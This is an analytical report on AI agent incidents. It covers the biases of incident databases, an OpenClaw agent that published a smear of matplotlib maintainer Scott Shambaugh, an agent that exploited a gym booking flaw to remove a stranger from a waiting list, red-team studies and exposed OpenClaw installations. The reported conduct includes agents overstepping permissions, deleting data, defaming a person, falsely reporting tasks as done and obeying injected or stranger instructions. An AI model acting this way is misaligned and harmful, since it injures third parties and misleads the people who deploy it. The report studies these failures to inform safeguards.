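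The dataset released by Allmendinger and colleagues could narrow this down. Their codebook separates deployers who are named in the sources, those who are only described, unknown deployers and personal use. Another label shows whether a listed company, a private AI company, another company, a public body or a private person is responsible for the incident. But the paper gives no totals for these categories, so it doesn't show how many of the 9,001 incidents came from people using AI privately.

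Such totals would also mix malicious deployers with careless ones. Personal use covers both a person who harasses an ex-partner with faked pictures and one whose agent wipes a hard disk by mistake. Under the codebook, coders record whether somebody used the system for its intended purpose or misused it, but not whether they took reasonable precautions. Careless deployers' accidents would also be scattered across several categories. An agent that deletes files falls under system failures, while one that emails a list of debtors to a whole sports club would probably fall under privacy.

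The results also depend on how researchers attribute incidents to companies. Allmendinger and colleagues attribute an incident to its deployer, or to the provider if they can't identify a deployer. When Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die in November 2024, the student was a private user, so they attributed the incident to Alphabet, which seems fair. But they would also attribute an accident to a company if a customer at home carelessly gave its finished agent too much access. They wouldn't attribute an OpenClaw accident to the company that supplied the model, because they don't count companies that supplied only the model inside someone else's system. Including such suppliers would add just 53 incidents to the matched set, although that figure leaves out OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models many agents use.

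*From Incidents to Insights* (Richards, Benn and Zilka, 2025) compared developers and deployers in an earlier snapshot of the AI Incident Database, covering all 962 incidents it held on 10 March 2025. The developer and deployer were the same in almost 45% of incidents. Neither was known in 9.4%, and about 80% of those cases involved deepfakes (realistic faked pictures, recordings or videos). In the remaining 46% or so, the developer and deployer were different or only one was known.

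The 45% is weak evidence that the risk lies with a few developers, because the snapshot predates OpenClaw by eight months and many of its incidents involve large technology companies running their own products. Richards and colleagues also warn that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics. They used an older definition of deployers, the organisations or individuals responsible for a system in real-world use, so repeating the count today would partly reflect changes in the editors' labelling.

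### Agents in the records

The AI Incident Database now has a page for *AI agent system deployers*. The first four incidents on it all happened during cybersecurity tests of models from Anthropic or OpenAI. Deployers listed in other entries include Yue and a man whose agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list.

The number of reports attached to each incident gives some idea of where journalists look. The three Anthropic test incidents have 16 reports each and the OpenAI one has 12. The gym incident has two. Yue's has one, as does an incident in Toronto in which Meta's Muse agent reportedly gave out a seller's home address and arranged a pickup the seller wasn't expecting. Each incident counts once however many reports it has, but an accident with no reports has no entry.

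The individuals who do appear are often people whose complaints spread easily. Besides Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, they include the founder of an AI startup who lost most of the files in his home folder and a software engineer who lost a live database. Most people who lose files to agents probably don't work in technology.

In *Scheming in the wild* (2026), Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London looked for accidents that don't reach the news. They collected 3.4 million posts from the social network X between 12 October 2025 and 12 March 2026. Each post mentioned AI together with words suggesting deceit, disobedience or alarm, and included an image or a link to a chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded all but 183,420 posts, and Claude Opus 4.6 scored those from 0 to 9 for the strength of the evidence. Of these, 895 scored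 at least 5, and merging posts about the same event left 698 incidents.

The 698 incidents cover much more than scheming, which means covertly pursuing goals that the user or developer doesn't share. Simple disobedience was enough for inclusion, and Yue's deleted email appears to be among the incidents. Most of the evidence is also fairly weak, with 516 incidents scoring exactly 5, the lowest passing mark. In the only incident that scored 8, an agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had rejected its code.

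Most of the harm was small or easy to repair, with some exceptions. One coding agent destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. Another, told to clear a cache, deleted everything on a user's drive, including years of photographs and work for clients. An agent managing a cryptocurrency's reserves was asked for a small sum but sent about $270,000 worth of tokens, and the price fell by 60%. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that such accidents may come from incompetence rather than scheming, though the distinction makes little difference to the students whose work was in the deleted system.

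The number of incidents rose from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, a 4.9-fold increase. Over the same period, the posts that passed the first filter grew only 1.7-fold and general complaints about AI 1.3-fold, so an increase in complaining probably doesn't explain the whole rise. But an increase in the number of people running agents easily could. OpenClaw didn't exist for the first six weeks of the study and was very popular by the end. If five times as many agents were running in the last month as in the first, the risk from each agent may not have changed. Nobody knows how many were running, so the study can't show whether agents became more dangerous or just more numerous.

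The study also doesn't sort incidents by deployer. Its examples include a 13-hour outage at Amazon's cloud business, which is not a small deployer. X users who post screenshots of their agents are more technical than most people, and employees often can't publish what went wrong at work. Even so, the study is the best available hint of how much the older collections miss. Shaffer Shane and colleagues found only a small fraction of their 698 incidents in the AI Incident Database. Part of the gap comes from different standards, since an agent that invents test results for its user may not cause what the database's editors would count as harm. But some of the missing cases surely involved real losses.

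The choice of sources has an even clearer effect on a list kept by METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* covers 44 cases in which an agent acted clearly against its user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests, and two came anonymously from companies that took part in its early 2026 risk assessment. The other 24 came from public documents, with 21 from Anthropic's system cards (reports it publishes with new models) and three from an OpenAI blog post.

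Anthropic's count is seven times OpenAI's because Anthropic had published more incidents in enough detail for METR to use, not because its agents misbehave seven times as often. A developer that published nothing would have no recorded cases unless METR caught its model misbehaving in a test. None of the 44 cases comes from a small deployer's own account, because METR's sources were its own tests and the companies.

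### Why counting incidents doesn't measure risk

An incident count uses two of the three factors in expected harm and adds another, the chance that somebody records the accident:

recorded incidents = (number of actors) × (chance that each has an accident) × (chance that somebody records it)

Suppose, with invented figures, that small deployers have 10,000 accidents in a year and one in a thousand reaches a database. Frontier developers have four and disclose them all. The database then shows ten accidents by small deployers and four by developers, a ratio of 2.5 to 1, when the true ratio is 2,500 to 1. If journalists take more interest in home agents the following year and five times as many accidents reach the database, the small deployers' count rises to 50 even though they had no more accidents than before.

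Incidents involving small deployers are probably much less likely to be recorded. Someone whose agent deletes the family photographs has no duty to report it and may be embarrassed. A careless deployer may not notice the problem, and strangers who are harmed may not know that an agent was involved. Allmendinger and colleagues likewise think that databases built on news coverage overrepresent large, English-speaking companies.

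But companies keep accidents to themselves too. Of the 1,901 incidents matched to company filings, the companies had reported only 33 in those filings. The EU's AI Act makes providers of high-risk systems report serious incidents to the authorities, but not to the public. METR says it can't rule out much more severe incidents that companies didn't disclose or didn't catch. An accident inside a laboratory that harms no outsider may leave no public trace, even if it was nearly a disaster. Correcting for missing reports would therefore raise both groups' totals, and the records don't show which would rise more.

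A simple count also leaves out how severe each harm was. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* scores the AI Incident Database's cases for severity in ten categories of harm and rates the quality of the information. This is clearly better than counting a rude chatbot and a fatal crash equally. But the scores depend on the same reports, so they still leave out cases nobody reported.

A few large companies appear repeatedly in the records, including as deployers of their own models, so some accidents involve the companies that develop AI. Individuals' agents have also destroyed data and harmed strangers, so small deployers do have accidents. These databases can't show how the total harm divides between large companies and small deployers, and neither could a larger database filled in the same way.

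### What a useful report would contain

Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, propose a way to investigate agent accidents, modelled on the methods used in aviation. They look for three kinds of cause. System factors come from how people built the agent, such as its training or the framework around the model. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as a vague request, excessive permissions or a web page with hidden instructions. Cognitive errors, as they call them, are visible failures in how the agent handles the task, such as overlooking a message or misreading what a file is for.

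News stories rarely include the information needed to tell these apart. Ezell and colleagues propose that incident reports give the exact version of the model and the system, the tools the agent could use and what each allowed it to do, and the relevant parts of the activity log with private details removed. They also propose that developers and deployers keep the full log for a time, including everything the model received, its reasoning and its actions. Developers and deployers would also keep a history of changes to the software and a record of how the agent got access to each tool.

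Shaffer Shane and colleagues list what appears to be Yue's accident as an agent that ignored repeated orders to stop. Yue's own account adds that the framework had condensed the conversation and lost her original instruction, a fault the framework's maintainers could repair. A reader who saw only the list might conclude that the developer should train a more obedient model. A log of the text the model received would show both the ignored orders and the missing instruction.

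Even a well-publicised flaw at a large company can leave such questions unanswered. In 2025 researchers showed that a single email with hidden instructions could make Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office assistant, reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but Ezell and colleagues point out that the public notices still don't explain why the safeguards missed the instructions, or whether the model failed to detect that they were hostile or detected it and followed them anyway.

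The information needed about a self-run agent is split between the deployer, whose computer holds the log and permission settings, and the model supplier, which has a copy of the requests and replies. In 2025 Anthropic kept its copies for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it had detected a breach of its rules. Some business customers have agreements that the supplier will store nothing. If a stranger takes two months to work out that an agent caused the damage, the deployer's copy may be the only one left, and the deployer may have deleted it.

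Sean McGregor, who founded the AI Incident Database, writes in an AI Incident Database essay that the effort to gather safety data is probably at an impasse, and that companies need to bring their lawyers and engineers closer together. Hobbyists have no lawyers or engineers, so a suggestion from Ezell and colleagues suits them better. They suggest asking users to volunteer diagnostic information, as many programs do after a crash. An agent framework could assemble most of the report automatically and let the deployer remove anything private before sending it. The report could include whether the deployer had changed the default settings, which would help separate careless deployers from those who had kept the defaults. If the maintainers also published how many agents were running, researchers could calculate the number of accidents per agent.

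## Two personal agents that harmed strangers

Most entries in the incident databases contain little about how the deployer set up the agent. Two OpenClaw accidents from 2026 are better documented, because the people who ran the agents described what they had asked them to do. In one, an agent published an attack on a volunteer programmer who had rejected its code. In the other, an agent removed a stranger from a gym's waiting list.

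### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a free Python library for drawing charts that users download about 130 million times a month. Maintainers decide which proposed changes enter the shared code, and people with AI tools had been sending them many poor ones. The maintainers therefore accepted new code only if a human who understood it was involved.

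In early February 2026, an agent called MJ Rathbun offered matplotlib a small speed improvement through GitHub. Shambaugh explains in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that he had reserved the task for beginners. He had spent longer describing and measuring the improvement than he would have spent making it, because he wanted somebody to learn from it. He closed the agent's request, and the agent replied with a link to a blog post about his "gatekeeping", dated 11 February. Willison (2026) recorded the exchange the next day.

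The post was about 1,100 words long. To write it, the agent went through Shambaugh's past contributions and searched the web for personal information about him. According to his description, reprinted in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, the agent accused him of prejudice, argued that he was insecure and afraid of competition, and presented invented details as fact.

About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw took the agent's side, mostly where people had linked to the agent's blog rather than to his. Ars Technica, a technology news site, then published an article with quotations that an AI tool had made up and attributed to him, though it took the article down and admitted the mistake. Shambaugh told the agent's deployer that the affair had "completely upended my life". He didn't expect lasting damage, but thought most people would have been much less prepared for such an attack. The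 maintainers later concluded that the speed improvement was too fragile to be worth having, so they wouldn't have accepted the code from a human either.

The agent meanwhile published an apology, left the attack online and kept proposing changes to other projects. Six days after the attack, its deployer came forward anonymously. Shambaugh asked them to shut the agent down, and its account became inactive.

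### What the deployer had set up

Shambaugh published the deployer's statement with his own analysis, and the AI Incident Database holds a copy. The deployer called the agent a "social experiment" to see whether it could contribute to open-source scientific software. It ran in OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine, with its own accounts. The deployer switched between models from several suppliers, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing.

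The deployer had told the agent to schedule its own jobs for finding projects, writing code and replying to comments. The agent also had to blog about its work, so the deployer could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When the agent reported a comment, the deployer usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". The deployer described their side of the conversation as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". After the attack, when the agent reported that people were unhappy, the deployer told it to act more professionally.

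The agent's personality file, SOUL.md, described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, to stand its ground when it was right, and not to let humans or AI "bully or intimidate" it. The file's only real rule was not to be an "asshole" or leak private information, and everything else was "fair game". The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and 12 Grams of Carbon calls it "a very tame configuration".

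It isn't clear who wrote the file. OpenClaw's standard version includes an invitation for the agent to revise it, and the deployer didn't know when the lines about standing its ground and championing free speech had appeared.

### Who wrote the attack

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the attack without its deployer's instruction or approval. He puts the chance that the deployer ordered it, or foresaw and approved it, at 20%, and the chance that a human wrote it while posing as an agent at 5%.

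A fair amount of evidence suggests that the agent acted alone. It already had a blog and the tools to publish on it. The code request, the attack and the apology all fell within 59 hours of continuous activity, and the agent produced long, researched posts faster than a person could have. The posts' style is typical of AI text, whereas the deployer's statement has spelling mistakes and uses a different apostrophe character. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which would be odd if the deployer had been trying to cause trouble. The deployer also had little reason to expect the attack post to attract so much attention.

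If the agent did act alone, the deployer may have written a combative personality file and then neglected the agent, or the agent may have made the file more combative by editing it. Shambaugh suspects a mixture. Some lines, such as "Your a scientific programming God!", look human-written because of their mistakes, while others read like AI text.

The main reason to suspect that the deployer ordered the attack is that outsiders can check so little. The deployer is anonymous, may have invented the personality file, and has released no log of the agent's activity beyond what GitHub shows. They could have sent the agent instructions at any point during the 59 hours. They waited six days to come forward, and The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes their apology, which begins with "if". Within two hours of the story spreading, somebody launched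 a cryptocurrency named after the agent, which suggests a profit motive, though Shambaugh thinks an unconnected opportunist was probably responsible.

For the remaining 5%, he points out that no agent was known to have done anything like this before. He also cites a Tsinghua University study, which estimated that humans posing as agents produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, the social network for agents.

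His odds seem reasonable. The speed, the style and the 59 hours make a human author unlikely, but they are much weaker evidence that nobody told the agent to retaliate, because a one-line instruction from the deployer would have left the same traces. Willison remarked at the time that the attack looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do unprompted, but that it would also have been trivial to prompt. The choice between 75% and 20% therefore depends heavily on the word of an anonymous person with good reason to play down their part. The agent's full log would probably show whether it was told to retaliate.

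Shambaugh argues that the exact explanation doesn't matter much, since harassment is now easy and hard to trace either way. That is true for the victim. But by his odds, there is about a one in four chance that the deployer ordered the attack, which would make it malicious rather than careless. Advice to read an agent's posts before it publishes them is useful only to deployers who would want to stop an attack.

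The deployer's conduct during the six days is easier to judge. By the time they told the agent to be more professional, they knew that people objected to what it had written about a named person. The deployer could have deleted the post or switched the agent off, but did neither, and didn't explain why in their statement. Shambaugh guesses that they were too interested in how the experiment would turn out.

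### The gym waiting list

On 10 August 2026, ABC News, Australia's public broadcaster, reported that a man's OpenClaw agent had exploited a flaw in his gym's booking system. The man was Andrew Bird, whom Men's Fitness identifies as head of AI at the technology company Affinda. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1642* dates the accident to 30 April. Bird had described the flaw on his company's website before ABC's report, in the week Anthropic announced its Mythos model.

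Bird first asked the agent, which was using Claude Opus 4.6, to book him into a popular morning class. It bypassed the site's limit on advance booking and reserved classes months ahead. Bird was also fourth on a waiting list. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* (2026) reports that he then asked the agent whether it could move him up. He didn't tell it to remove anybody. The agent used a flaw in the booking software to remove the person at the top of the list, described this as a test, and told Bird that he was now third.

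When Bird asked the agent to put the other person back, it couldn't. It apologised and told him it should have tried a dry run instead of a live one, according to The Next Web's *Told to book a gym class, an AI agent hacked the website*.

Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes the trigger as "an innocuous request to book a sold-out fitness class". That is a fair description of Bird's first request, but less so of his second. People normally move up a waiting list only when somebody ahead of them drops out, so there may have been no legitimate way to do what he asked about. The agent had also just got round one of the site's limits, which he could have taken as a warning. Still, he had asked whether something was possible, and the agent went ahead and did it to a real person.

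Much of the coverage relies on Bird's own records. ABC's report drew on chat logs and screenshots that he supplied, according to The Hacker News' *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026). The AI Incident Database's entry relies on that report and Bird's own post. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, published a notice about the accident the next day, but the notice attributes the facts to ABC (ASD, 2026).

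In his own post, *When my AI agent hacked my gym, Mythos stopped feeling theoretical*, Bird wrote that the agent could cancel other members' reservations, but not that it had removed anyone. He has since deleted the post and declined a BBC interview. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, found considerable public scepticism about the story, largely because Bird works for a company that sells AI products. The story may well be true, but its most important event, the stranger's removal, is much less certain than the headlines suggest.

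The security company Aikido tested whether an agent would behave this way. It built an imitation gym website with the flaws Bird had described, and connected it to Claude Opus 4.6 through an April version of OpenClaw. In nine of ten runs the agent broke the booking limit, five times after the user's first message. In two runs it cancelled another (imaginary) member's confirmed booking. None of the researchers' messages told it to exploit a flaw.

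This makes Bird's account more believable, but it doesn't show how often an ordinary booking request would end the same way. All ten conversations began with a request to look at the website's technical workings, and Aikido ran no comparison in which the user just asked to book a class. It also switched off the model's extended reasoning, and the researchers thought the model would probably have refused more often with it on. Two cancellations in ten runs are compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 3% to 56%.

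### Who could have prevented the harm

The deployers could have prevented both accidents by making their agents ask before doing anything that affected somebody else. MJ Rathbun's deployer had been more careful than many, running the agent on an isolated machine with separate accounts to keep it away from the deployer's own files and passwords. But these precautions protect only the deployer, because an agent on an isolated machine can still publish a blog post about a stranger if the machine is connected to the internet. To protect Shambaugh, somebody had to read the post before the agent published it, but the deployer had told the agent not to ask first.

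Bird's mistake, if it was one, is harder to avoid. ASD advises people to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive, and most people would put a gym booking in that category. Its advice that a human review and approve what an agent does, particularly when other people use the same service, would have helped more. Bird could have refused permission to remove somebody from the list if the request for approval had described the action in plain language. The agent needs to ask only before it publishes something or changes another person's records.

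Anthropic had some warning of the behaviour in the gym case. Its report on Claude Opus 4.6, published with the model in February, described the model as "overly agentic" at times, meaning it took risky actions without asking first. Anthropic judged that this wasn't serious enough to affect the release. In a difficult test described in the same report, the model wrongly refused 0.04% of harmless requests, compared with 8.5% for the earlier Claude Sonnet 4.5. Users want fewer pointless refusals, but a developer also has to make sure the model still stops when a harmless request leads to a harmful step.

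Oliver Smith, a researcher at Aikido, suggested that a model's safeguards may react too strongly to explicit requests and too weakly to indirect ones. The same weakness may have contributed to the attack on Shambaugh, although it isn't clear which of the deployer's models wrote it. Shambaugh argued that ChatGPT and Claude would refuse to write such a post if asked on their websites. One of his readers replied that people wouldn't ask for a smear directly but for an emotional argument against discrimination, which the model might well write.

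If a model behaves badly in nine runs out of ten, other people's agents built on it will probably do the same on a similar website, so correcting the model would do more good than advising each deployer. Peter Steinberger, OpenClaw's creator, told Information Age that the latest models from the leading developers usually reject such behaviour. Opus 4.6 usually didn't in Aikido's tests, and Aikido didn't test newer models.

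Steinberger also said the gym accident could have happened with any agent framework. He is probably right, but frameworks can still make a difference. OpenClaw could require approval by default before an agent publishes anything about a named person, though it would need some way to recognise such posts. It could also keep a dated record of every change to SOUL.md. That record would have shown whether the deployer or the agent wrote the combative lines, though it wouldn't have stopped the attack on Shambaugh.

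In February, The Star's *OpenClaw user says AI went rogue, highlighting risks of agents* (2026) quoted Steinberger saying OpenClaw was for "tech savvy people that know what they are doing". He blamed the main security breaches on users who hadn't read the guidelines. Neither accident fits that explanation well. Bird runs AI at a technology company, and MJ Rathbun's deployer knew how to isolate a machine and rotate models. If people like these can't foresee what their agents will do, a warning aimed at beginners won't be enough.

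The gym's software supplier could have prevented the removal by fixing the flaw. That would have worked whatever the model, the framework or the deployer's instructions, and would also have stopped a human who found the same flaw. Niusha Shafiabady, a professor of IT at Australian Catholic University, told Information Age that the AI hadn't created the vulnerability but had found it faster than a human would. This new speed matters for small businesses, which could once hope that nobody would bother to look for flaws in their websites.

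Matplotlib had no equivalent flaw to fix. Its rule kept the agent's code out, but the agent then used an ordinary blog to attack the person who had enforced the rule. GitHub was better placed to act, because it hosted both the agent's account and its blog. 12 Grams of Carbon argues that a self-run agent leaves "no obvious leverage points" except the companies that supply the models, since everything else runs on the deployer's own hardware. But an agent that harms strangers usually has to reach them through somebody else's service. GitHub could have taken down the post or suspended the account once somebody complained, although many people would already have read the post by then.

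The accident at the gym better supports the idea that risk depends on developers, because an everyday request was enough to bring out a tendency that Anthropic had already seen. The attack on Shambaugh depended more on one person's choices, and a different deployer using the same models could have prevented it by reading a single blog post.

### Six agents in a laboratory

Researchers can learn more from agents they run themselves, because they have the logs and know what everyone asked for. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues ran six OpenClaw agents for two weeks in February 2026 and invited twenty AI researchers to try to break them. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Each had its own isolated virtual machine and permanent storage. The agents had email accounts, and they shared chat servers with their owners and, in some cases,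 with other agents and people. They could run any command and rewrite their own instructions.

The researchers' eleven cases include agents that obeyed strangers, gave away sensitive information, damaged the systems they ran on, or used computing resources without limit. Some agents accepted a false identity or passed unsafe practices on to other agents. Others reported that they had finished a task when they hadn't, which is a serious problem for a deployer who relies on the agent's summary.

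In one case, a researcher who wasn't the agent's owner asked it to keep a made-up password secret. The agent revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was, so she asked it to delete the email containing the password. It had no tool for deleting email. When she kept pressing, it suggested a "nuclear" option of resetting its whole email account on the machine. It asked her to confirm, and she did twice. The agent then wiped its email set-up and lost access to its mail, without properly checking that the secret was gone.

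The agent had asked for approval before doing something drastic, as safety advice recommends, but it had asked the wrong person. Its owner had no say and lost the use of the email account. A rule requiring human approval therefore needs to specify which human, and the framework must be able to tell that person from everyone else.

The agents were also less independent than their reputation suggests. They rarely set up scheduled jobs unless their owners told them to, and they often stopped to ask for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act alone. Getting an agent to check email and reply when appropriate took several days, because it kept answering messages it had already answered. MJ Rathbun's deployer had dealt with both habits by telling the agent to schedule nearly everything itself and to stop asking. If Shapira and colleagues' agents were typical of the time, the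 deployer had to arrange MJ Rathbun's independence.

The experiment can't show how often such failures happen to real deployers. Shapira and colleagues were looking for weaknesses, which a single example can demonstrate, and didn't estimate failure rates. They also gave the agents wider powers than OpenClaw's default settings and ignored its security advice, which warns against letting untrusted people talk to an agent directly. Some real deployers ignore the same advice, but the experiment didn't measure how many. Most of the testers were also trying to cause trouble, whereas nobody was attacking Bird's agent or MJ Rathbun.

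Fernando Irarrázaval got a more reassuring result when he invited the public to email his OpenClaw agent and try to trick it into revealing a secret. Willison (2026) reported in June that about 2,000 people had made 6,000 attempts and all of them had failed. If the attempts had been independent and equally skilful, we could be 95% confident that the chance of success was below about 1 in 2,000 per attempt. They weren't, so a determined expert might have had a better chance.

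The agent used Claude Opus 4.6, as two of those in *Agents of Chaos* had, but Irarrázaval's test was much narrower. Strangers could reach the agent only by email, and they had only one goal. He had also written rules telling it never to reveal passwords, run commands or change its own files because of something in an email. A careless deployer might not have added such rules. Even so, the challenge cost him $500 in model fees, and the volume of incoming email led Google to suspend the account.

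## OpenClaw installations left open to the internet

Strangers could reach Irarrázaval's agent only by email. Tens of thousands of other deployers gave strangers a more direct route by leaving the web page that controls their OpenClaw agent open to the internet. Security companies regularly scan the whole public internet for such pages, so this mistake is easier to count than most because the count doesn't depend on journalists or deployers reporting it.

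### How a private page becomes public

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, an early survey by a company that maps the internet, confirms that by default the gateway accepts connections only from its own machine, so other computers can't load the control page directly. This is inconvenient for deployers who want to use the page from another computer, especially those who rent a machine in a data centre and can't use it in person. OpenClaw's documentation recommends an SSH tunnel, an encrypted link that brings the page to the deployer's own computer, but it is easier to change one setting so that the gateway accepts connections from every network. BestHub's *250k+ OpenClaw Instances Exposed Online* reports that many people do this, and that some then set no password or one as weak as "a". A home router would usually still block strangers, but a rented machine often has a public address and no such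 barrier.

Container images can also leave OpenClaw open to the internet. A program in a container has to accept connections from outside the container before even its host machine can reach it, so the image listens more widely by default and the deployer has to restrict access on the host. This difference in defaults may explain why two scanning companies disagree. SecurityScorecard, which rates companies' security, reported that OpenClaw listens to every network by default, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. Censys reported that it does not. OpenClaw's documentation supports Censys's report for ordinary installations and SecurityScorecard's for container images.

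Some deployers put a relay program in front of the gateway, which can also let strangers in. Zheng, Tan and Lin (2026) explain in *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* that early versions of OpenClaw didn't require a password for connections from the same machine. If the relay ran on that machine, a stranger's connection could look like the deployer's own and get through without a password.

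Most of the copies Censys found in January still required a token, which works like a long password, so finding the page wasn't enough to get in. An intruder who gets in gains the same access as the agent. According to Techzine, this includes the keys and passwords to connected services, files on the computer, logged-in browser sessions, and cryptocurrency wallets. The intruder can also message the deployer's contacts under the deployer's name, so the harm can spread to people who have never used an agent. Since the agent is supposed to read files and send messages, the deployer may not notice anything odd.

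It isn't clear how often this has happened. Zheng and colleagues cite an investigation by Krebs on Security that found hundreds of control pages leaking complete configuration files, including keys. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breaches, but that doesn't show that the intruders got in through OpenClaw. Attackers are looking for exposed installations. On 31 March the monitoring company GreyNoise saw 9,993 addresses probing OpenClaw's usual port, the numbered channel on which it listens, and classed 3,282 of them as malicious, though other programs use the same port. A researcher at the SANS Internet Storm Center recorded 52 probes for AI software on a decoy server between 10 March and 13 April, apparently all from one source.

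The OECD's incident monitor covers the exposed installations in a single entry, *Tens of Thousands of OpenClaw AI Systems Exposed to Security Breaches* (2026). Its AI-written summary mentions data breaches and takeovers in several countries.

### The counts and why they differ

OpenClaw's first release with a control page came out on 5 January 2026. Six days later, Censys found two exposed copies, according to *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (Pogorelec, 2026). The number of exposed copies grew from about 1,000 to more than 21,000 in the last week of January.

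Infosecurity Magazine later reported SecurityScorecard's first total in *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, and Constantinescu (2026) reported a much larger total in *135,000+ OpenClaw AI agents exposed online as misconfiguration fuels takeover risk*. In March, Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks ran a live Censys search during an interview with VentureBeat. A week later, the blog CyberDesserts ran its own search for *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026). The latest figure appears in Sabin (2026), *Companies are building with AI — and exposing new security risks*.

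| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Number | What they counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 January | Censys | 21,639 | Control pages, by page title |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | 40,214 | Installations, by page icon |
| Same day | SecurityScorecard | Over 135,000 | Internet-facing installations |
| 24 March | Maor, using Censys | About 500,000 | Results of a live search |
| 31 March | CyberDesserts, using Censys | 63,070 | Installations answering on four ports |
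| 7 April | Censys | 85,478 | Control pages |
| July | Censys | Over 54,000 | Control pages |

The table combines figures from different methods, which explains most of the apparent 23-fold rise in exposure in under two months and the steep drop within a week that followed.

One machine can run several copies of OpenClaw, so installations outnumber addresses. SecurityScorecard found 40,214 installations on 28,663 addresses, and only 23,505 of those installations had an active control page. Counts also depend on the search method. SecurityScorecard found the 40,214 by searching for the small icon that browsers show beside a page's title, while its search by title found 24,034. Some of the difference was real growth during the investigation, but title searches can also miss installations because the program had three names in a week. Censys' January search covered only the two older names.

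The jump to 135,000 within a day is too large to be mainly new installations. HEAL Security's *15,200 OpenClaw Control Panels with Full System Access Exposed to the Internet* reports an updated SecurityScorecard snapshot of 42,900 addresses, which is 50% more than before, not three times as many.

The figure of half a million is even less believable as a count of exposed control pages. Maor said he had found 230,000 the week before. Seven days after the half-million count, CyberDesserts got 63,070 from the same search engine, Censys, and a week after that Censys published a count of 85,478. More than 400,000 installations are unlikely to have vanished in between. Maor's search probably matched many things besides live control pages, such as old records or several records for one machine.

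CyberDesserts made the opposite mistake when it announced that exposure had fallen 53% since February. It had compared SecurityScorecard's count of 135,000 with its own count of 63,070 from Censys. Censys' published counts were still rising and had almost quadrupled between the end of January and 7 April.

The comparison between April and July is more reliable because Censys counted control pages both times. It shows a fall of about 37%. The July figure is also consistent with another report. *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers* (Hinton, 2026) states that the most exposed AI product, a workflow program called n8n, had more than twice as many exposed servers as OpenClaw. Since n8n had 113,926, OpenClaw must have had fewer than 57,000.

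### Old versions

On 29 January the maintainers released a version that fixed three serious flaws. The best known let an attacker steal the token and take control of the agent if the deployer clicked a malicious link. Conscia, a security company, points out that this attack went through the deployer's own browser, so it worked even when the control page was private. Deployers who had never exposed anything to the internet also needed the update, and internet scans couldn't count how many of them hadn't installed it.

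Eleven days later, most of the exposed installations were still running older versions. News reports gave two figures for how many were vulnerable, which don't obviously fit together. SecurityScorecard classed 63% of installations as vulnerable but said attackers could take control of 12,812. That is 32% of the 40,214 installations, or 45% of the 28,663 addresses.

Most likely, the 63% includes installations with any known flaw, while the 12,812 includes only those with a flaw that allows a takeover. Both figures could instead describe the same installations, with the 63% calculated from a smaller total of about 20,300, perhaps the installations whose version the scanners could read. Either way, 63% is not the share of all the exposed installations that an attacker could have taken over.

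Even the figure of 12,812 was probably estimated from version numbers. An independent researcher, Maor Dayan, found 42,665 exposed installations and actively verified 5,194 of them (12%) as vulnerable, which is best read as a minimum.

In SecurityScorecard's updated snapshot, the number open to takeover had risen to 15,200, but their share of the addresses had fallen from 45% to 35%. New deployers may have been installing the fixed version while many earlier ones had not updated theirs.

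Running an older version of OpenClaw doesn't by itself show that a deployer was careless, because a new release came out about every two days and a deployer could fall behind over a weekend. Missing a fix for a takeover flaw is more serious, but the deployer first had to hear about the fix. According to Claw Times, in March there was still no way to update many installations at once, and each administrator had to update by hand.

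Slow patching isn't limited to hobbyists. Censys could read the version on 89% of exposed n8n servers, and 76% of those ran a release with at least one critical flaw. The typical server was 103 releases behind, or about four months. Censys also followed Cleo, a file-transfer product sold to businesses. In a typical month before late October 2024, 1.9% of its exposed servers moved to a newer version. The disclosure of a critical flaw raised this to 38.4%, and after reports of real attacks, 63% had upgraded by January. In all four business products that Censys tracked, the oldest versions kept almost the same share for more than two years, probably because nobody was maintaining those servers. A hobbyist who loses interest in an agent but keeps paying for the rented machine would also leave an outdated server online.

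### What deployers and developers reported

Scans can find an open page but not why somebody opened it. In *Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email* (October 2026), Akhond, Khatun and Uddin looked at what people wrote about OpenClaw's security. They collected more than 25,000 posts published between January and July on 13 Reddit forums, and 358 issues labelled as security-related on OpenClaw's GitHub page.

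Two language models filtered the Reddit posts, and the researchers kept the 1,218 that both models flagged. Two people then read each post independently, with a third settling disagreements, which left 162 posts about concrete security concerns. The same procedure left 180 GitHub issues. Readers then matched each report to a standard public list of software weaknesses, counting a report more than once if it described several. They found 521 weaknesses of 59 types:

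| Category | Weaknesses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Access (weak logins, excessive permissions) | 184 | 35.3% |
| Exposure of private data | 96 | 18.4% |
| Injection (untrusted text treated as instructions or code) | 87 | 16.7% |
| Execution (unsafe add-ons and other code) | 61 | 11.7% |
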